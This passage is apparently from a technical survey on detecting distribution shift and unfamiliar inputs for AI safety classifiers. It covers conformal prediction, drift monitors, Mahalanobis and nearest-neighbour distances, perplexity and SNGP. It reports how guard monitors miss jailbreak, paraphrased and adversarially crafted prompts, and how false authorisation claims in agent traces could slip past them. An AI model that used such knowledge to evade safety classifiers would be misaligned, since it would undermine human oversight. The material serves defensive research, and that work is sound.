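*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this correction restores the guarantee if the ratios are right and the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. The base-rate correction assumes nearly the opposite, that harmful and safe conversations each look as they did before but the probability of harm at a given score changes. A developer who can't tell which kind of change has happened doesn't know which correction to use.

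Nobody knows the true ratios either. The standard way to estimate them is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and convert its probabilities into odds. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such a classifier can perfectly separate a few hundred old inputs from a few hundred new ones, even if only by chance. Every old case then gets a ratio near zero, and the new case gets an enormous one. In the formula above, no cut-off reaches the required share, so the set includes every label, which makes it valid but useless.

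Lin and colleagues avoid these useless sets by replacing the new case's ratio with a fixed number, such as the largest weight among the calibration cases. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, their method covered the right answer more reliably than ordinary conformal prediction when the subject changed.

For safety classifiers, the evidence comes from a single-author preprint, Leong (2026), *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. Leong tested four classifiers, limited the ratios to between 0.1 and 10, and fixed the new case's weight at 1. For three of the four, including Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, the estimator separated old cases from new ones perfectly, and nearly all 300 calibration cases got the minimum weight of 0.1. Giving them equal weights is the same as not reweighting them. The cut-off moved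 only from about the 271st smallest score to the 279th, because the new case's weight was fixed at 1.

For Llama Guard 3 on paraphrased harmful prompts, coverage dropped from 89% to about 18%, and reweighting recovered 1.5 percentage points. The system gave no sign of the failure. It still returned ordinary-looking prediction sets, and the effective sample size, a common diagnostic, was at its maximum of 300 because the weights were all equal.

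Leong then compressed the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the ratios. On a collection of public jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The collapse returned for both with 128 dimensions. In a control test on one of the other classifiers, Leong split harmless prompts at random into "old" and "new" groups. The estimator separated them with 94% accuracy on the data it was fitted to, but did no better than chance on held-out prompts. Some of the separation is therefore an artefact of having too many dimensions for too few cases.

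The recovered coverage is weak evidence that the repair works. Every calibration case was safe and every shifted case was harmful, so there were no calibration cases similar to the shifted ones to give more weight to. Leong also did not measure how large the prediction sets became. With two labels, a set that contains both always covers the right one, and a higher cut-off puts both labels in more sets. Coverage may have recovered mostly through these two-label sets, which are abstentions.

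### Same question, different score

Sometimes the calibration data contain no examples like the new inputs, so reweighting cannot help. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four language models for 90% coverage on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. Coverage fell to 74% when the same kind of questions came with an invented transcript in which several other models all gave the same wrong answer. Transcripts in which the other models disagreed or all gave the right answer did not lower coverage.

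The questions had the same distribution as before, so every density ratio is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. The shift was in the probability that the models assigned to the right answer. If the transcript is counted as part of the input, there is no fixed distribution to estimate a ratio for, because whoever writes the transcripts can change them at will.

Coverage was also much lower on some questions than the average. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor and looked at questions on which it was unsure but its sets still usually contained the right answer. Coverage on these questions fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was 76%. Small sets usually signal certainty, but they could also be wrong. Among questions where the transcript changed the combined predictor's top answer from right to wrong, 12% ended with a set containing only the wrong answer, compared with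 71% for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest single model they tested.

Recalibrating on questions with misleading transcripts brought coverage back to 90%, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts only when the set contains a single answer would then have acted on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when the models answered alone.

Hu and Su did not test safety classifiers, but a guard model that reads an agent trace faces a similar problem, because the trace may include other agents' false assurances that an action is authorised. If the calibration traces contain no false assurances, the guarantee doesn't extend to traces that contain them.

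### Noticing a change without labels

A developer can watch the distribution of a classifier's scores for signs that the traffic has changed. Leong's monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number of reference scores and raises an alarm if their cumulative distributions differ too much at any point. In 86.8% of 800 test runs, it raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

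The test was easy because each stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The monitor can also raise an alarm when the classifier is not making errors. In one of the five kinds of change, the software cut off long prompts, so two-thirds of them reached the classifier as harmless filler text, and the monitor still raised alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, as they would be in a real service, the false alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

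Gradual changes are harder to detect. In a simulation, the monitor caught the change 80% of the time only once about 20% of the stream had shifted. A method that accumulates small deviations reached the same rate with 4% shifted, but took about 930 prompts to detect the change. Even 4% is forty times the share of harmful conversations in the running example. Harmful prompts that score like safe ones barely change the distribution of scores. In a test with a small set of prompts designed to fool one of the classifiers, that classifier's own monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

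Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, monitor estimated errors instead of raw scores. They train two probes on a guard model's activations to estimate the probability that a verdict is wrong, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" verdicts. An unusual number of likely errors in either group raises an alarm, so even a conversation that the guard model passes can count as suspicious.

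They tested this on Llama Guard 3 with ten categories of harm left out of the probes' training. For each, they increased the new category's share of traffic from zero to 30% over 19,000 conversations. The monitor detected all ten, at a median share of 11.5%. By that point, about 420 conversations from the new category would have arrived. In a service with 0.1% harmful traffic, a new category may never come close to 11.5%.

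After an alarm, the system labels some recent conversations and refits the probes. In 79 of 100 episodes, this restored performance to nearly its earlier level within the label budget. In the other 21, the guard model itself needed fine-tuning. The labels came from an LLM judge, so any mistakes the judge makes consistently carry over to the repaired system.

### Updating the cut-off as labels arrive

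Online conformal prediction doesn't assume exchangeability and adjusts the cut-off as the system runs. Most versions need the correct label after every prediction, which a moderator doesn't have. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs labels only for a small random sample of cases. The system sends these cases to a person or a stronger model instead of making a prediction.

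The system starts with a list of candidate thresholds. A strict threshold keeps only the likeliest label, and a loose one also admits labels whose probability is somewhat lower. Each label from the sample shows which thresholds would have produced a set containing it. Thresholds that would have succeeded gain weight, with more for the strict ones, and the system picks its next threshold at random according to these weights. A setting $\beta$ controls how much it favours coverage over small sets. For $K$ thresholds and $T$ conversations, Skalse and colleagues prove that

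$$\text{expected coverage} \ge \beta - \frac{2\sqrt{\ln K} + 1}{T^{1/3}},$$

when the system asks for labels on a fraction $T^{-1/3}$ of the conversations. Those conversations count as failures in the coverage figure. With 64 thresholds, a million conversations and $\beta = 0.95$, the guarantee is about 90% and requires 10,000 labels.

They tested the method on WildGuardMix, a public set of ordinary and adversarially rewritten prompts. Their classifier, trained only on ordinary prompts, sorted each prompt into "safe" or one of 13 kinds of risk. It was 78.5% accurate on ordinary prompts and 59.1% accurate on rewritten ones. With $\beta = 0.75$ and 64 thresholds, the sets for the rewritten prompts contained the right label 72% of the time, and the method used labels for about 5% of the prompts. The formula guarantees only 48% for a stream that short.

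Those sets contained three labels on average. If one of the three is "safe", the moderator still has to decide whether to block the prompt. The guarantee also limits only the average error rate over the whole stream. A 10% limit allows 100,000 errors in a million conversations, which is again far more than the number of harmful ones. And the proof assumes that the stream is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover users who change their requests after seeing which ones get through.

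## How is distance from the training data measured?

A classifier's confidence reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between labels, not how far it lies from the training data. If the safe training examples form a cluster on the left and the unsafe ones a cluster on the right, with the boundary between them, an input far to the left of both clusters gets a very confident "safe", even though nothing in training resembled it.

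### Why confidence rises far from the data

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. These networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of these networks tends to 1 as the input moves ever farther out in almost any direction.

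The argument takes any input $x$ and multiplies it by a growing number $\alpha$. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. There the logit difference is

$$d = \alpha s + b,$$

where $s$ and $b$ are fixed. Unless $s$ is exactly zero, $d$ grows without limit. With $s = 0.1$ and $b = -2$, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.27 at $\alpha = 10$, 0.95 at $\alpha = 50$ and 0.9997 at $\alpha = 100$. Temperature scaling only delays the rise, and a rule that abstains at low confidence never triggers.

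The theorem applies when the network is piecewise linear, the inputs can grow without limit, and no two labels have identical weights in the final region. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly cover images.

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extend the argument to ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They increase one feature of the input while holding the others fixed. If every logit of every member depends on that feature in the final region, the highest label probability, the variance, the entropy of the mean score and the mutual information all settle at fixed values.

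The fixed values can be high. If each member also gives the feature a different weight for each label, every member ends up assigning nearly all its probability to one label. The mutual information is then zero if five members agree and 0.97 bits if they split three to two. An ensemble may therefore flag a distant input, but this depends on how its members extrapolate, and the signal stops growing with distance.

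Neither theorem strictly applies to a guard model, because text consists of discrete tokens and a language model's attention layers are not piecewise linear. Ulmer and Cinà leave open the cases of discrete features and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The argument applies to a linear activation probe, which is piecewise linear with a single region, as long as its input activations can grow.

Some classifiers lose confidence far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink as the input gets farther from a training example. Hein and colleagues show that far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero and all labels get about the same probability. For other networks, a developer can compute the input's distance from the training data separately.

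### Mahalanobis distance

Before its output layer, a guard model represents a conversation as a vector of several thousand activations. Most distance measures compare these vectors because there is no obvious way to measure distance between raw texts. Mahalanobis distance, unlike ordinary Euclidean distance, accounts for how much the training data vary in each direction.

Suppose there are only two activations, which are uncorrelated and have means of zero and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The point (4, 0) is two standard deviations from the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is 2. The point (0, 2) is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but it is four standard deviations away, so its Mahalanobis distance is 4. If the activations were normally distributed, about one training example in seven would have a Mahalanobis distance of at least 2, and about one in 3,000 would have a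 distance of at least 4.

For an activation vector $z$, a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the general formula is

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}.$$

The matrix also accounts for correlations. If two activations usually rise together, an input that raises one and lowers the other gets a large distance.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a detector for classifiers that are already trained.

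1. Run the training examples through the network and record their activations.
2. Average the activations for each label $c$ to get a mean $\mu_c$.
3. Compute one covariance matrix for all labels from the differences between the examples and their label's mean.
4. For a new input, compute the squared distance to each mean and keep the smallest.

Work on text, such as *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), adopted the same formula. The method requires no retraining. With 4,096 activations, the matrix has about 17 million entries, and each distance takes roughly that many multiplications, far fewer than a guard model with billions of parameters needs to process the conversation.

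The method assumes that the activations for each label follow a normal distribution and that all labels have the same covariance. Lee and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule then gives a classifier of the same form as a network's usual output layer. But such a layer can also work on activations with other distributions, so its presence doesn't show that the assumption holds. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on an image classifier's activations and rejected normality. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that activation vectors vary too much in length to fit the assumption. Scaling every vector to length 1 consistently improved Mahalanobis-based detection across 44 image models.

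Estimating the covariance also takes a lot of data. With fewer examples than activations, the covariance matrix has no inverse. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which uses Mahalanobis distance to detect jailbreak prompts, stabilises the estimate with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, a method that blends the measured covariance with a much simpler matrix.

### Subtracting what all inputs have in common

The squared distance adds up one term for each direction, so thousands of uninformative directions can hide the effect of a few informative ones. With 1,000 independent directions, the squared distance of a familiar input averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. If an unfamiliar input is five standard deviations out in one direction, that adds only about 25 to its squared distance.

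Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in an image classifier. Unfamiliar images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance and looked ordinary in the rest. Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more normal distribution to all the training data, ignoring labels, and subtracts the squared distance to it:

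$$\text{relative distance} = \min_c D_c(z)^2 - D_0(z)^2.$$

Suppose that, in one direction, two equally common labels have means of −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1. The combined data then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 10. For an input at 8, the squared distance divided by the variance is 25 from the nearer label's mean and 6.4 from the overall mean. This direction contributes the difference, 18.6, to the score. Familiar inputs contribute about zero on average. In directions where the two labels have the same mean, the two distances cancel.

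In the experiment on images, the relative version raised the AUROC from 75% to 81%. (AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 50% is chance.)

With only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", however, the cancellation removes too much. The overall covariance then differs from the shared one only because the two means differ, so the relative distance depends only on the score that a linear classifier fitted to the same means and covariance would give the input. A conversation that is strange in every other respect gets the same relative distance as an ordinary one with the same score. This is a serious loss, because Feng and colleagues found that plain Mahalanobis distance helped most with conversations far from the line along which their safe and unsafe examples lay. To use the relative version, a developer would need finer labels,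 such as categories of harm and topics of harmless conversation.

### Distance to the nearest examples

A single mean can be misleading. If a guard model's safe training examples are half about cooking and half about tax law, their mean lies between the two groups, where there may be no examples at all. An input at that point has a Mahalanobis distance of zero.

Sun and colleagues avoid this by measuring distance to individual training examples. They scale each activation vector to length 1, compute the ordinary distance from the new input to every stored example, and sort the results. The score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest example,

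$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

A larger $k$ makes the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example less sensitive to one odd example that happens to be close. The method does not assume any particular distribution. In effect it estimates density, because a distant $k$-th neighbour means there are few examples around the input. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding this distance matches the best possible rule based on the estimated density if unfamiliar inputs are equally likely anywhere outside the dense regions. That condition would not hold for inputs chosen by someone trying to get past a classifier.

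One comparison of nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance used a standard ImageNet classifier, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, nearest-neighbour distance also accepted 55% of unfamiliar images, while Mahalanobis distance accepted 87%. The averages were closer on CIFAR-10, at 29% and 38%. Mahalanobis distance was better there at recognising photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar, accepting 9% of them compared with 28% for nearest-neighbour distance.

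In a network trained to place images of the same class close together, scaling the vectors to length 1 cut the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar by 61 percentage points. Before scaling, familiar images tended to have longer vectors, which could be far apart even when they pointed in similar directions.

The main drawback is storage. A million conversations with 4,096 activations each take up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per number. But Sun and colleagues got almost the same results with a random 1% of the ImageNet training images, reducing $k$ from 1,000 to 10. Searching the full set added about 3 milliseconds to the 7 milliseconds the network took per image, while searching the 1% sample added no measurable time.

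The trust score also uses nearest neighbours, but it evaluates a particular verdict. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, first remove a fraction of each label's training examples, those whose tenth-nearest neighbours are farthest away. This gets rid of outliers, which may have the wrong label. They then compute

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest example with a different label}}{\text{distance to the nearest example with the predicted label}}.$$

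If a guard model labels a conversation "safe", and the nearest safe and unsafe examples are at distances of 0.3 and 0.6, the trust score is 2. If the distances are swapped, the score is 0.5, which suggests the verdict may be wrong. The ratio is a poor measure of novelty, since distances of 3 and 6 also give a score of 2. For an input very far from all the examples, the two distances are nearly equal and the score is close to 1.

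If the labels are well separated and certain other conditions hold, the accompanying theorem guarantees that a verdict with a high trust score probably matches that of the best possible classifier. Even that classifier can be wrong about an ambiguous request, such as the one about the locked car. In experiments, the trust score identified correct verdicts better than the classifier's own confidence did when the data had a low or moderate number of dimensions. High-dimensional data were harder, which is a concern for vectors of several thousand activations.

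### Perplexity

A developer can also measure unfamiliarity from the text itself, using a language model that has learned to predict the training data. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})\right).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Perplexity averages over tokens because the probability of the whole text shrinks with every token. Without averaging, a long ordinary conversation would look stranger than a short bizarre one.

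Feng and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained model to predict entire safe conversations, including the user's messages, and treat high perplexity as a sign that a conversation is unfamiliar. This method needs no labelled harmful examples and assumes nothing about how the activations are distributed, but it requires running a second language model on every conversation.

The average can also hide a short anomaly. Suppose 190 tokens have a probability of 0.5 and ten have a probability of 0.001. Each of the ten is 500 times less likely than each of the others, but the perplexity is 2.7, not much higher than the 2 it would be if all 200 tokens had a probability of 0.5.

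### Training the network to preserve distance

Distance between activations is informative only if the network gives different activations to different inputs, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. For example, a guard model can map an honest and a dishonest report of a function call to almost the same vector if the difference never affected a training label.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, propose a method called SNGP that changes the network to prevent this. They want the hidden layers $h$ to satisfy

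$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert,$$

with $L_1$ above zero, so that different inputs stay apart and similar inputs stay close. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. If the correction changes by at most a fraction $a$ of any change in the input, the block multiplies distances by a factor between $1-a$ and $1+a$. SNGP enforces this with spectral normalisation. After each training step, it estimates how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector and scales the matrix down if the answer exceeds a limit.

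The guarantee weakens with depth. For $a = 0.5$ and 12 blocks, distances could shrink to 0.02% of their original size or grow 130-fold. The distance between inputs must also be meaningful, which is harder to ensure for text than for physical measurements.

SNGP also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training activations. With an exact Gaussian process, logits approach zero far from all training data, so when there are two labels, the probability of each approaches 0.5.

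Liu, Lin and colleagues tested SNGP with BERT, an early language model, on requests to a virtual assistant. The model had to recognise requests outside the 150 services it knew. The ordinary network had an AUROC of 89.7%. Spectral normalisation alone raised this to 92.2%, the new output layer alone to 94.1%, and both together to 96.9%. SNGP took 17 milliseconds per request, compared with 10 for the ordinary network and 84 for an ensemble of ten.

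Ren and colleagues reported 97.9% on the same benchmark using plain Mahalanobis distance on an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. The set-ups may differ in detail, but the result suggests that developers can do about as well without changing how they train the model.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) combines the two approaches. It trains a network with spectral normalisation, then fits a normal distribution to the activations for each label. Low density indicates epistemic uncertainty. If the density is high, the entropy of the network's output indicates aleatoric uncertainty. Ideally, the drug slang from the earlier example would have low density, while the locked car would have high density and high entropy. An older alternative, deterministic uncertainty quantification, measures the distance to a centre for each label and penalises the network's gradients during training. It gives only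 the total uncertainty, as *probly* (2026) notes, so it can't separate the two kinds.

### Choices that change the answer

The same formula can rank conversations very differently depending on which activations it uses. Feng and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance worked better on the activations of their fine-tuned guard model than on those of a pretrained model. Similarly, Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT raised the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance from 75.5% to 97.9%. They suspect that fine-tuning removes features unrelated to the task, but it may also remove features that would have revealed a new kind of harm. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object more generally that a large distance between activations is not the same as being out-of-distribution. The next section covers this objection.

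The choice of layer also affects the score. Feng and colleagues use the final hidden layer. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers of image classifiers often gave better scores, and they took a weighted sum of the scores from several layers. In one test, this raised the share of unfamiliar images detected from 54.5% to 91.5%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. They learned the weights from validation examples, so the result depends partly on how well those examples are chosen.

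A language model also produces a separate vector for every token, and a developer has to reduce these to one score. The last token's vector can draw on the whole conversation, but it may mostly reflect how the conversation ends. Averaging the vectors can dilute a short anomaly, as averaging does with perplexity. Taking the largest distance of any token would catch the anomaly, but long conversations would get higher scores because they contain more tokens.

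Next, the developer decides which examples count as familiar. Feng and colleagues fit the normal distribution only to safe conversations, so even a well-known kind of attack can get a large distance, which helps if the aim is to catch harm. Fitting it to both safe and harmful conversations gives a purer measure of novelty, because known attacks then count as familiar. For a reviewer who checks "safe" verdicts, distance from the safe examples seems more useful. Such a verdict is suspect when the conversation is unlike any safe example, whether it resembles a known attack or nothing in the training data.

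The threshold should come from safe conversations that the developer did not use to fit the distance. For nearest neighbours, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sorts the distances of $n$ reference examples and takes the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$ as the threshold, much like the cut-off in conformal prediction. If the reference examples are also the ones searched for neighbours, the developer must not count an example as its own neighbour.

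Setting a Mahalanobis distance threshold on the same examples used to fit the mean and covariance can make it far too low. Suppose a developer fits them to 10,000 conversations, each represented by 4,096 normally distributed activations. The squared distances average about 4,100 for those conversations but about 6,900 for new conversations from the same source, because the covariance matrix also fits chance patterns in the training sample. A threshold set on the training examples would flag almost every new conversation.

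Research on images often accepts 95% of familiar inputs. This corresponds to a 5% false positive rate, which is too lenient for moderation.

A system that uses distance alongside a guard model also has to put the two on a common scale. Mahalanobis distances in the experiments by Feng and colleagues typically ranged from 50 to 100, much larger than the guard model's logits. (Large values are normal, since the squared distance of a familiar input averages roughly the number of activations, and the square root of 4,096 is 64.) They add the scores with a weight $\lambda$:

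$$S_{\text{combined}} = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{distance}}.$$

They choose the largest distance weight $\lambda$ that doesn't reduce the guard model's recall on familiar harmful conversations at a 1% false positive rate. This choice requires no examples of unfamiliar harm.

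## When does distance from the training data mislead?

A moderator who uses distance to choose which verdicts to review assumes that the classifier is usually right about familiar inputs and more often wrong about unfamiliar ones. Distance does not flag a harmful conversation that looks familiar but that the classifier passes as safe, and it wastes reviewers' time on harmless conversations that look unfamiliar but that the classifier handles correctly.

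### When training discards the difference

Ordinary training can give different inputs the same activations, which researchers call feature collapse. If a harmful conversation has the same activations as a safe training example, any distance computed from the activations is the same for both. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) points out that feature collapse can make even a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty should grow with distance, confident about unfamiliar inputs.

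In a clear example, Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks to 95% accuracy, then tested it on photographs of dogs. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, and its activations for dogs fell almost entirely among those for cats. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

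A classifier's test accuracy doesn't show whether its distances are misleading. In *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), networks with and without collapsed features perform equally well on a toy dataset of two interleaved crescents. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors of unfamiliar images on 56 image classifiers that had the same architecture but were trained differently. Average detection performance first rose with classifier accuracy and then fell, so the most accurate classifier may not have the most informative distances.

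The degree of collapse varies. Distance worked well on the ordinary BERT that Ren and colleagues fine-tuned, but that model had to distinguish 150 kinds of request. A guard model with two labels has to preserve fewer differences between inputs, so it may need the spectral normalisation that *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* recommends to counter collapse.

### Errors in the middle of the training data

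An input can also be genuinely similar to the training examples and still get the wrong verdict. In the earlier example, annotators labelled questions about a new drug as harmless because of a gap in their guidelines. Another question about the drug is close to many training examples, and the classifier confidently labels it "safe". Its trust score is also high, because its nearest neighbours have the same wrong label.

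The closest evidence on this problem comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They used a detector that draws the smallest box around the training activations for each label and flags anything outside. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes. When they drew the boxes without such images, the detector caught 77% of the network's errors on average instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision.

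The filter would not help with the drug questions. A guard model that has learned the wrong labels appears to classify those examples correctly, so the filter keeps them. Someone has to notice the gap in the guidelines and relabel the data.

### Strange inputs with high likelihood

Perplexity and other density-based measures rely on unfamiliar inputs being improbable under a model of the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) find that generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, give higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. They show that one simplified type of model would do this whatever parameter values it learned. They suspect that the models capture low-level statistics of images rather than their meaning.

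A normal distribution shows how this can happen. Suppose that familiar inputs have 1,000 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their squared distance from the mean averages 1,000. Unfamiliar inputs with the same mean but half the variance, such as smoother images, have an average squared distance of 500. The log density for familiar inputs falls by half the squared distance, so it is about 250 higher at the unfamiliar inputs. Their Mahalanobis distance is also smaller, so neither measure would flag them.

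The mean has the highest density in this example, yet a random draw would practically never land near it. This suggests looking for atypical inputs, including those with unusually high density. Li and colleagues accept that typicality is closer to what people want, but object that different definitions of it lead to very different detectors and that the choice among them can be arbitrary. They also cite Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) for a narrower explanation based on the design of certain layers in one family of generative models.

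Their main objection applies even to a perfect density model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})},$$

and a model of the training data provides only the denominator. In their example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct model of the familiar inputs flags whatever is far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 86%. A badly wrong model with its mean far to the left ranks inputs from left to right, and its AUROC is 92%.

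Li and colleagues found a similar conflict with real images. They fitted normal distributions to an ImageNet classifier's activations, as Mahalanobis distance does, and then gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that is equal in all directions. This worsened the fit to the training data but steadily improved detection of unfamiliar images.

### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

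Guérin and colleagues asked how useful a detector would be if it identified unfamiliar images perfectly. They could simulate one because they knew which dataset each test image came from. They measured what share of the classifier's errors the detector rejected (its error recall) and what share of its rejections were errors (its error precision). They tested two networks on each of 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets contained new kinds of object, some contained distorted images of familiar objects, and the rest contained adversarial images, which had small changes designed to fool the network.

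For new kinds of object, every rejection was justified because none of the network's labels could be right. Median error recall was still below 93% because the network also made errors on familiar images. Recall was lower on distorted and adversarial images, where the detector also rejected many correct labels.

Their brightness example shows both problems. The network was 93.7% accurate on the original test images. The table gives the network's accuracy on brightened copies and how a perfect detector would perform on an equal mix of originals and copies.

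| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Error recall | Error precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

When images are brightened by a factor of 2, four out of five rejected verdicts are correct. The recall figures also depend on the proportion of brightened images. If only 1% of the images had been brightened by a factor of 2, the perfect detector would have caught 3% of the errors, because nearly all the other errors would have been on ordinary images.

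Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors, including Mahalanobis distance and methods based on the classifier's confidence. The detectors ranked differently at finding unfamiliar images than at finding errors. The researchers recommend judging a detector by the errors it catches, which a developer can measure on any labelled test set.

### Two questions that are not "is this unfamiliar?"

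Li and colleagues go further and argue that no detector built on an ordinary classifier measures whether an input is unfamiliar. Uncertainty-based methods measure whether the classifier has trouble choosing among the labels it knows, and activation-based methods measure whether the input's activations are far from the training activations. An unfamiliar input can get a confident label and have activations close to the training activations, while a familiar input can get an uncertain label or have activations far from them.

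Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects that each deserve a label. Classifiers are rightly uncertain about these photographs, even though they are familiar. When Li and colleagues compared them with images of objects outside the ImageNet classes, uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

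The same thing happened with text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on its own dataset. With the threshold set in the same way, an uncertainty-based detector accepted more than 90% of examples from two other datasets as familiar. This is a failure only if the goal is to recognise a new source. One of the two datasets, SNLI, uses the same task with different sentences, so the model may have been right about many of its examples. Guérin and colleagues would not want a monitor to reject the examples the model got right.

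Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error in activation-based methods comes from feature collapse. They trained a linear classifier on activations from both familiar and unfamiliar images, though no real detector has the unfamiliar ones to learn from. The classifier still could not fully separate the harder sets, and they call the remaining error irreducible. Strictly, that is too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one can't.

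Distance can also mislead because most directions in the activation space are irrelevant to whatever is new. Using only 32 to 256 directions, chosen with the unfamiliar images, raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them in advance. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to subtract irrelevant directions using only familiar data, brought little or no improvement except on one older type of network.

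*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) describes how a common test can inflate published results. Researchers tune a detector on half of an unfamiliar dataset and test it on the other half. A direction that identifies that particular dataset passes this test perfectly, even if it is useless for anything else. In the paper's experiments, holding out whole datasets removed the gains that more elaborate ways of combining activations had shown on the usual test. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem because they use no unfamiliar examples to set the weight on their distance score.

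### Why the usual remedies fell short

Li and colleagues tested several proposed remedies. Adding Mahalanobis distance to the classifier's confidence helped some models recognise unfamiliar textures but gave no clear benefit on two other datasets. The sum can help only where at least one of the scores is informative, and both become uninformative when features collapse.

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give all labels equal probability on a set of unfamiliar examples. It improved detection of most new kinds of object, but not of handwritten digits, which looked little like the outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy on distorted images of familiar objects by more than 10%. A guard model trained this way might likewise classify ordinary threats less confidently when they are written with unusual spelling.

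Another option is to add a label for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It put bottles and cans in the extra category but failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines than cups.

They also object to using epistemic uncertainty. They argue that a model with unlimited training data becomes certain of its parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty vanishes even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment, detection got worse as the training data grew. However, they trained only a linear layer on fixed activations, which has so few parameters that enough data determines them all. A more flexible model could fit unlimited familiar data in many ways that give different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The result is more worrying for ensembles of linear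 probes that use the same activations than for ensembles in general.

Performance improved slowly with model size. Even the largest image model in the comparison, pretrained on internet-scale data, had more than 5% irreducible error on the hardest dataset. The best available detector had a higher error rate than this minimum, mostly because it could not identify the relevant directions.

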